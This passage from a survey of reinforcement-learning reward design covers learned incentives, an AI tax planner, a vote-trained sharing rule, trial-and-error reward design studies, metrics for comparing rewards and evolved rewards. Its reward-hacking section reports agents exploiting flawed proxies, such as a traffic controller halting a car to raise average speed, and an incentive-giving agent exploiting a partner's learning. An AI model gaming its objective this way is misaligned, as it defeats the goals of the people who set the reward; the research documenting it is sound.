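1. The agents play an episode. Agent j's reward at each step is its reward from the game plus all the payments it receives.
2. Each agent updates its policy on this total, θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β Σ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ), where β is the learning rate, π(aₜ) is the probability it gave to its action at step t, and Gₜ is its return from then on.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
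4. Each agent i changes its incentive function ηᵢ to increase its own return from the game in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

The gradient in step 4 is the chain rule again, with one term for each recipient:

dJᵢ/dηᵢ = Σ ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ′ × dθⱼ′/dηᵢ − c × dLᵢ/dηᵢ

Lᵢ is the discounted total of agent i's payments in the first episode, and c is the weight of the cost. A higher payment for an action raises Gₜ whenever the recipient takes that action, so the update makes the action more likely. The second episode provides evidence of whether this helped the payer.

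A simpler design would give each agent an extra action, "give reward to another agent", and train it in the usual way. But ordinary training credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, and the reward usually changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it over several episodes. Training therefore accounts for what the agent loses by giving reward, but seldom for what it gains.

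The method was sensitive to the weight c. If it was too large, payments fell to zero before agents could learn what they achieved, and if it was zero, agents might make payments that achieved nothing. Yang and colleagues found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. They used 0.0001 in Cleanup, where payments cost the payer almost nothing, and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were free. The example of the reluctant designer suggests why such small weights were needed. The policies' learning rates were 0.001 or less, so the benefit visible after one update is tiny compared with the full cost of a payment.

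### What the paying agents did

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Let p be the incentive a player gives its partner for cooperating and q the incentive it gives for defecting. The partner's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to p − q − 1. Because the giver gains 2 when its partner cooperates, its gradient raises p and lowers q until p − q exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, though the proof leaves out what a player loses by giving incentives. In their experiments, the two players' combined reward approached −2 per round, the best possible.

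When a LIO agent played with an ordinary learner, their combined reward was close to −3. The LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating.

In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and they lose 1 each for doing so. The highest possible total is 9 with two agents, when one pulls the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two pull it. LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Ordinary learners stayed in place or went to the closed door, and agents with a "pay" action succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

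In another version, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. The agent at the door used LIO, the one at the lever was an ordinary learner, and their total reward again approached 9. But the ordinary learner's average reward was below the 0 it would have earned by doing nothing. Once it had learned to pull the lever, it explored less and kept pulling even when the incentives didn't make up for the penalty. Gradient training had led the LIO agent to exploit the way the other agent learned. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to stop agents from misusing incentives to exploit others.

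They also tested LIO in a smaller version of Cleanup, with two players and episodes of 50 steps. One LIO agent learned to clean, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected far more apples than ordinary learners or agents with a hand-designed aversion to inequality, and almost as many as two agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

Yang and colleagues tested the apple collector's incentive function on scripted agents during training. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. After 40,000, it also rewarded misses, apparently because the collector's real partner hardly ever missed by then and the function had lost the distinction. An incentive function trained with a competent partner may therefore give poor incentives to a beginner.

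### Knowing how the recipient learns

The basic version of LIO uses the other agents' policy weights and learning updates directly. Yang and colleagues also tried a decentralised version, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions and simulates their updates. This version solved the two-agent and three-agent Escape Rooms, but more slowly than the basic one. It still requires knowing what the others observe, what rewards they receive, and that they learn by reinforcement learning. A company that pays customers or suppliers rarely has this information.

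The method in *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) requires much less knowledge, but its setting is simpler. An agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and learns their average rewards. Before each choice, a payer offers an incentive for every action, then sees only which action the agent takes. If the agent chooses well, the average reward plus incentive must be at least as high for that action as for any other. The payer uses these comparisons to estimate the agent's rewards, allowing for some mistakes by the agent.

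Dogan and colleagues prove that the payer's total loss, compared with a payer that knew all the rewards from the start, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers any learning algorithm whose chance of a wrong choice stays within a certain bound. But the setting has only one agent, which does not try to mislead the payer and whose choices don't change the state of the world, unlike cleaning in Cleanup.

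### A planner that sets taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes for a simulated population. Four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses, which earn 10 to 30 coins each depending on the builder's skill. An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the agents share the revenue equally. An agent's utility depends on its coins C and its accumulated labour L:

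u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

Each extra coin therefore adds a little less utility than the one before.

The planner learns by trial and error, with the same algorithm as the agents, rather than by calculating a gradient through their learning. Its reward is the change in social welfare. Zheng, Trott and colleagues used two measures of welfare as outer scores. One is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with more weight on poorer agents. The other is total income multiplied by equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. For example, four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins have an equality of 0.67 and a score of 67. Taxes that gave all four the same amount would raise the score only if total income stayed above 67.

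Training the planner and the agents together is unstable because every change in the taxes changes the agents' rewards. An agent that faces the full penalty for labour and high taxes before it can earn anything may learn to do nothing. The agents therefore started in an economy without taxes, where the penalty for labour rose gradually. In the second phase, they faced highly random taxes under a cap that started low and also rose. This taught them to respond to many tax rates before the planner began to optimise. The second phase lasted a billion steps.

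In a one-step economy with 100 agents, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal under those conditions. In the trading economy it did better than the formula:

| Measure of welfare | Gain with 4 agents | Gain with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | Over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × total income | Over 12% | 8.6% |

The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder makes that agent buy less wood and stone, so the agents who gather these materials earn less, even though the tax doesn't apply to them. The comparison was fair to the formula in one respect, because Zheng, Trott and colleagues tried many values for how strongly incomes respond to taxes and used the one that worked best. That value was about 3, while a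 standard estimate from the simulated data was 0.87.

High earners also learned to alternate between high-income and low-income years, which moved some of their earnings into lower tax brackets. The planner kept its advantage despite this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that how tax schedules rank depends on the measure of welfare and on the actions the simulation allows. In the experiments, the Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on weighted utility but often lost to them on equality times income. The agents also couldn't emigrate or hide their earnings, so the planner never had to allow for either. The learned schedules changed with the map and with which agents started near the resources, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues couldn't explain them intuitively. A related paper on the same framework, *Building a Foundation for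 Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls its work a proof of concept and advises against using its learned policies in practice.

### A sharing rule chosen by vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested their learned rule on people and used votes as the outer score so that they wouldn't have to define welfare themselves. In each of ten rounds, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One player, the head, gets 10 coins per round, and the other three all get the same number, which is at most 10.

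Suppose the head contributes 5 of its 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2, and three simple rules divide them as follows:

| Rule | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin it contributes, so it gains by keeping its coins. Payment by coins contributed removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Payment by fraction favours the poorer players, but here the head ends the round with 8.9 coins, less than the 10 it started with, and may stop contributing.

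Koster and colleagues first trained networks to imitate the contributions of several thousand people in earlier games. These virtual players voted, with some randomness, for whichever of two rules had paid them more relative to their starting coins. Another network then learned a rule that would win their votes against payment by fraction, the winner of a simulated tournament among 100 rules of this kind. Because payouts change smoothly with the rule, the researchers could compute gradients through the game itself, with a statistical correction for the players' whole-number contributions. The virtual players' weights stayed fixed throughout, so their contributions changed only in response to what happened in a game.

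People then played under the learned rule and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by fraction. The learned rule also pays roughly by fraction, but gives almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. The 54.5% result is the most informative because it compares the learned rule with a simple one that anyone could write down. In the most unequal games, where the other three players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the learned rule won 47.4% of votes against payment by fraction, which was not a reliable difference.

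A further experiment measured how much the rule depended on the simulated players used to train it. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but with players that used gradient steps to maximise their own earnings. These players voted by the same formula as the virtual humans and differed from them only in how they decided what to contribute. The second rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who have most of the votes. With real people this failed, because the head player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. Overall, 57.2% preferred the rule trained with virtual humans. When all the players started with 10 coins, the two rules did about equally well.

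The learned rule also won 63.3% of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

The main objection is that a search for votes can favour a majority at the expense of a minority. Koster and colleagues accept this general danger but consider it less serious for their question, since the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the outer score. They present the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, without handing decisions to an AI system.

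### Gradient search compared with evolution

Differentiating through the learner's updates requires the most knowledge. The designer must know the learner's update rule and have its parameters or a good model of them, and the reward must change smoothly with η. Evolution needs none of this, so it works with learners it can't inspect and rewards written as programs. The tax planner is in between, because it follows a gradient for its own policy but treats the taxpayers' learning as part of an unknown environment.

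Gradient methods make it practical to train reward networks much larger than the tiny ones evolved for Cleanup. They also improve the reward during a single training run, whereas evolution needs a population or many separate runs. The computation needed for LIO's gradient grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The gradient is noisy, however. It multiplies an estimate of how the reward changed the learner by an estimate of how that change affected the designer, and both may come from only one or two episodes. When Yang and colleagues used the same episode for both estimates to save computation, the agent setting the incentives had more variable results, earned less and gave out more reward than necessary. Evolution also uses noisy scores, but it can average them for longer before each update, as the search for shared reward networks did.

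To find payments that are worthwhile only later, a method must take enough learning into account. Yang and colleagues propose tracing the gradient through several updates, but the calculation grows with every update it includes. Evolution accounts for all the learning that happens before it scores a candidate. If it compared payments of 0 and 2 by the earnings after 100 updates, it would choose 2 even for the designer with B = 3. With a very short inner loop, it would make the same mistake as the one-step gradient.

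Yang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. In the Escape Room with fixed roles, they added an agent that gave rewards under a fixed policy for many episodes, then learned from a single score, the average result at the end. Like an evolutionary search, it could learn without information about how the recipient learned. It improved the total reward much more slowly than LIO, even though they chose a recipient that learned fast for this test.

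## 2020 to 2025: Doubts about choosing rewards by trial and error

People who write rewards by hand work much like the outer loop of a search. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers examined how this procedure goes wrong, and most of what they found also applies to automated searches. A reward may score best only because it suits one learner or had lucky test runs, and the score used to rank candidates may be flawed. Other researchers developed tests that compare reward functions without training an agent.

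### Thirty experts design a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people from four US universities design rewards this way. The participants had studied or used reinforcement learning. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

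The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' Hungry-Thirsty world with episodes of 200 steps. As before, the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, and a reward is a set of four numbers. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination. They received a $10 bonus if it ranked in the top ten when the researchers retrained it.

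To check whether a reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under it and compared how often an agent following that policy would eat to the highest rate possible. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward under which even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing in some layouts.

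The main cause was that participants treated the reward as a grade for each situation, whereas an agent adds rewards up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. As a ranking of situations this is reasonable. But suppose the food is nine moves from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. An agent that is lucky enough to arrive before it gets thirsty earns 0.3 per step on the way, eats for about ten steps, and walks back hungry and thirsty:

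9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

The trip takes 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in that time, so the best policy is never to eat. 83% of the study's participants graded situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards, that is, fitted them too closely to one algorithm or its settings. They trained new agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with any of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. The researchers excluded the other eight because they had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easy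 layouts.

The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53% figure. A gap of 20,000 points is only four extra fed steps per episode, and each average came from ten runs. For a participant who had tried four rewards, the test also had nine chances to find a gap. Some gaps were very large, though. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 points with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

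### Rankings that change with the learner

The stronger evidence for overfitting comes from experiments without human participants. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents ten times on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. At 0.07, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on only 53.5% of pairs. With 107 of the participants' rewards and four different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

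Noise in the scores pushes such correlations towards zero, so the problem is probably smaller than they suggest. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with 1,000 new runs, and the differences remained. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, and for about six steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

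### When fit to a learner is a defect

In the work on optimal rewards, a reward ought to fit its learner, down to the learner's initial value estimates. Booth and colleagues call the same kind of fit a defect. In their definition, M(r, D) is the average score of agents that learn from reward r, where D is a range of algorithms, settings and environments. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a smaller set D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies both

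M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

So r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses over the full range. If D and D₁ are the same, no reward can be overfitted. The two views therefore disagree mainly about whether the learner will change. Take two invented rewards:

| | Score with learner 1 | Score with learner 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward X | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Reward Y | 70 | 60 | 65 |

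A designer who will always use learner 1 should choose X. One who may switch should choose X only if the chance of staying with learner 1 is above two thirds. The study's participants were like the first designer because their bonus depended on the combination they submitted, so it was sensible for them to fit the reward to the algorithm.

The learner changes when somebody upgrades the algorithm, or when researchers use one reward to compare several algorithms. A reward developed with one of those algorithms gives that algorithm an unfair advantage. In a group, an agent's partners also change as they learn, even if the algorithm stays the same. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learner. This is close to the distinction between evaluation and guidance that Liu and colleagues drew in 2014. Booth and colleagues also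 question searches that fix the reward before tuning the rest of the learner, as the AutoRL work on robot navigation did, because the best reward may change with the network.

If the learner may change, the search can score each reward over a range of learners. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* to find out which of two rewards was better. They trained agents with three algorithms, six learning rates, three rates of random action and ten seeds, or 540 runs per reward. For a group, the search should also vary the partners, for example by drawing them from agents trained under other rewards. Even without varying the partners, a search with 1,000 candidates would need 540,000 runs, so most searches would have to screen candidates with a few learners and save the full range for the finalists.

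The results also depend on the choice of learners. Muslimani and colleagues' three algorithms are similar and all use a table of values, so a reward that works with all three might still fail with a neural network. Averaging suits a designer who won't tune the learner for the chosen reward, whereas Singh and colleagues' 2009 method, which scored each reward at its best learning rate, suits one who will.

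### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a search tests 16 equally good rewards, each with a true score of 50. It trains one agent on each, and the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 68, 18 points above its true score. With 1,000 candidates, the highest draw is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 82. A larger search therefore tends to produce a higher winning score even when no reward is better than the others.

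Noise also hides real differences. If one of the 16 rewards has a true score of 55 and the others stay at 50, the best reward gets the highest score only about 14% of the time when each is run once. Averaging 25 runs per reward reduces the standard deviation to 2 and raises the chance to about 75%.

Booth and colleagues' results seem to include a case of this. In ten runs, one reward averaged 232,055 points with DDQN and 107 with another algorithm, A2C. They chose this reward for further testing because it had the largest gap between algorithms. In 30 fresh runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had shrunk by nearly half, as one would expect if luck had helped to make it the largest.

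Training new agents on the winning reward with fresh seeds, and reporting only their scores, avoids this bias. The old scores have to stay out of the average because the search picked the winner for having high ones. In an evolutionary search, surviving parents also need new scores, or one lucky run can keep a poor reward in the population for many generations. An unlucky run is harder to correct because a search rarely goes back to rewards it has eliminated. This is how a conventional reward could drop out of Muszyński and colleagues' Pong search.

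Testing with fresh seeds shows only that the reward works under the conditions used in the search. To find out whether it works elsewhere, the designer has to keep some maps, learners and partners out of the search and test the final reward on them once. If the designer sees the result, changes the reward and tests again, the held-out conditions become part of the search.

### The outer score is also a proxy

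If the outer score measures the wrong thing, repeating the test with different seeds will not reveal the error. Suppose the depot in the earlier example counts a parcel each time it passes a scanner. A search might then find a reward that leads the robots to carry the same parcel back and forth past the scanner, and that reward would score highly every time the test was repeated.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when such reward gaming is possible. J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and the proxy is the reward that stands in for the true one. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

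J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true result. The definition doesn't require that training would actually make this move.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise it while lowering the true reward.

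This second proxy is safe only if the robot makes definite choices. Suppose one robot cleans just the kitchen, while another tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. The proxy gives the first robot 0 and the second 0.5 on average, but their true values are 1 and 0.5, so it ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The proof is about rewards that add up over time, so it doesn't directly cover an outer score such as equality or a share of votes, but the same kind of problem can arise with those scores.

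In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined how often training exploits these gaps. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, trained agents with networks of different sizes on each reward, and measured the intended result. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward while the intended result got worse.

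In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway and an entry road. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger networks stopped a car on the entry road, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

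The change was sudden in four of the five cases. The reward and performance on the goal rose together up to a certain network size, beyond which performance on the goal dropped sharply. Reward searches often use small networks and short training to save computation, so a reward can pass every test in the search and still fail when somebody trains a larger agent on it.

Pan and colleagues designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in practice. Five may also be an undercount for those nine, because it is based on changes in network size. The Atari game isn't among the five, but longer training on one of its flawed rewards eventually made the intended result worse.

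Later work has mostly tried to improve the definition. Cassidy Laidlaw and co-workers argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the strict version is too broad, because almost every useful proxy counts as hackable. They first require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, so that it is reasonable to optimise. Reward hacking then occurs when the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes a method that rules out such hacking under the conditions of its theorem.

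The newer definition is easy to turn into a check on a reward search. The reference can be the policy in use before the search, and people can use measures that the outer score leaves out to judge whether the new behaviour is worse. Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among responses to flawed objectives. For a reward search, this would mean not training the final agent much longer, or with a much larger network, than the agents that tested the reward.

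### Comparing rewards without training

Training an agent shows how a reward works with one learner in one world. The agent may fail because the reward is wrong or because the learner is weak, and it may succeed even if the reward is wrong about situations that never came up. For example, suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A until someone blocks the way, and then it goes to C instead of B. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and proposes a way to compare two reward functions directly, called the EPIC distance.

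The distance should be 0 for rewards that differ only by a positive multiple or by potential-based shaping, since neither changes the best policy. The first step removes the shaping. It replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average subtracts the same amount. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance:

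D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rewards that agree perfectly have distance 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

Here is a calculation for a world with two states, "far" and "goal", where the plain reward is 1 for ending a step at the goal. The shaped reward adds a bonus with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 at the goal and 0 at "far".

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the adjustment |
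|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Far to goal | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal to far | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the adjustment, the correlation is 0.74 and the distance would be 0.36. After it, the two columns are identical and the distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is its distance from the true reward, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the sample covers the moves that the best policies make. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/8, and this threshold is lower if the coverage is poor.

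In their experiments, the distance was a better guide than the bound suggests. An agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal, and several methods learned a reward for this task from examples or comparisons. Agents trained on rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward itself. Two other rewards, from a method that learns a reward and a policy together, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. The policies learned alongside these rewards did well, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did very badly. Rewards from population-based training could fail in the same way.

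The measured distance between two rewards depends on the sample of moves used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reached that spot, so the distance from the correct reward was only 0.02 when computed from its moves. The distance was 0.40 when computed from a mixture of random and expert moves.

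Later distances use more information about the world. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where their values are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain few of the possible moves. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also treats two rewards as equal if they differ on individual outcomes of an action but have the same average across those outcomes. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst possible loss is small, and a large one that it is substantial. EPIC guarantees neither by that paper's measure of loss. However, a STARC distance holds for only one set of world dynamics, so a designer has to recalculate it when the dynamics change, while EPIC is meant to cover worlds the designer hasn't seen.

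All these methods need a true reward to compare with, and designers seldom have one. Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient uses a person's preferences instead. The person ranks the two behaviours in each recorded pair, and the same behaviours are ranked by their return under the reward being tested. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

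In their example, a car can drive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average return of 4, so it ranks above the parked car by average return, although a person would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

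Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when the designer had not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of this effect is very uncertain. The coefficient hardly reduced the work, since designers who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

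### What a distance of zero leaves out

EPIC, STARC and the alignment coefficient all ignore potential-based shaping, so none of them can show whether shaping helps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much shaping can matter. Their agent crosses a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They used the ideal potential, the true value of each cell, so the best action always earns 0 and any other action earns less.

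Agents whose value estimates started at 0.01 learned the route quickly. Those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, often more than once. If they start at −1, even a bad action can look better than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat whichever it took first.

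A designer can correct this through the reward, because adding a constant to the potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. With γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at 1, the correction raises every reward by 0.01, except on the final move. The corrected and uncorrected rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, but an agent may learn quickly from one and hardly at all from the other. This effect had already appeared in 2009, in the small negative rewards for hunger from Singh and colleagues' search.

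A large distance can mislead too. The best reward in that search penalised thirst, which the fitness measure ignored, so its distance from fitness is above 0. A designer who rejected rewards far from the objective might have rejected this one. The distances test whether a reward could be used for evaluation, and a reward can be good for guidance without passing that test.

The distances compare rewards for one agent in a world with fixed rules, but in a group, other learners keep changing what an action leads to. Shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, so two rewards at distance 0 may lead the same group to different results, and the only way to find out is to train the group.

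| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New runs with fresh seeds | A winner that was merely lucky | Fit to one learner, map or set of partners |
| Held-out learners, maps and partners | Learner dependence | Flaws in the outer score |
| Larger agents, longer training and other measures of the result | Reward gaming that starts only under harder optimisation | Harm that nobody measures or notices |
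| EPIC or STARC distance | A reward that ranks policies differently from the true one | Learning speed, and moves missing from the sample |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | Disagreement with a person's preferences | Learning speed, and behaviour the person wasn't shown |

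## 2020 to 2025: Rewards that evolve by survival

Ackley and Littman's world had no outer score, so there was no flawed score for a search to exploit. A reward function became common there only because the creatures that had it left descendants. Several researchers returned to this design in the 2020s with agents that learn by modern methods.

As in that world, each agent inherits a reward function, usually with small random changes, learns from it throughout its life, and has offspring if it gathers enough energy. There are no rounds, and nobody ranks the candidates. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general arrangement as a slow outer process, such as death or reproduction, that keeps a fast but possibly misguided learner in check. The designer still sets the rules for energy, birth and death, and these largely determine which reward functions survive,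 as a score otherwise would.

### A standard that moves with the population

Singh and colleagues defined the best reward for one agent in a given range of environments. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) explains why this definition identifies no lasting best reward in a population. If only one agent learns, its environment stays the same and some reward is best, but when every agent learns, each agent's environment keeps changing. The best reward changes with it, so evolution has no clear fixed point.

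Suppose ten agents live between a meadow that grows 60 units of food a day and a wood that grows 40, and agents in the same place share its food equally. If all ten inherit a reward for being in the meadow, each gets 6 units. A mutant rewarded for being in the wood gets 40, so its reward spreads. Once four agents live in the wood, everyone gets 10 and neither reward has an advantage. If all ten lived in the wood, each would get 4. The same reward can therefore bring an agent 40 units of food or 4, depending on how many others have it, and these amounts would change if the agents learned to drive each other away.

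### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, tested whether sensible rewards would emerge from random ones. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled, two-dimensional world. At each step an agent's energy changes as follows:

e ← e + (items of food eaten) − 0.00002|a| − 0.001

Here |a| is the strength of the agent's push. A resting agent uses up the energy from one food item in 1,000 steps, and an agent pushing as hard as it can does so in about 300. The risk of death rises as energy falls and grows exponentially with age. The chance of having a child rises with energy, up to 1 in 2,500 per step. (The formula printed in the paper makes this chance fall with energy, apparently because a minus sign is missing.) The child starts close to its parent and takes 40% of the parent's energy.

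These rules work only within narrow limits. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy cost of movement, all ten of their test populations died out within about a million steps.

The reward has two inherited weights:

r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_move × |a|

Both weights start near 0 and can range from −10 to 10. Half of all mutations change a weight by less than 0.02, but about one in 80 changes it by more than 1. Newborns start with a random policy network, so an agent with a bad reward can't survive on innate skills, as it could in Ackley and Littman's world.

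In five runs of about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations each, the food weight became positive every time and mostly ended above 4. Kanagawa and Doya had expected a negative weight for movement, because moving uses energy. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, who have to explore before they have eaten, even though it makes experienced agents waste energy. This is plausible because the average agent lived for about 6,300 steps and updated its policy once every 1,024 steps, so it had time for only about six updates.

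The layout of the world also affected which rewards evolved:

| World | Average life in steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, with sparser food | 5,718 | Positive | Like the baseline, but somewhat lower |
| Smaller, with denser food | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
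| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Food cluster that moves | 6,794 | Like the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

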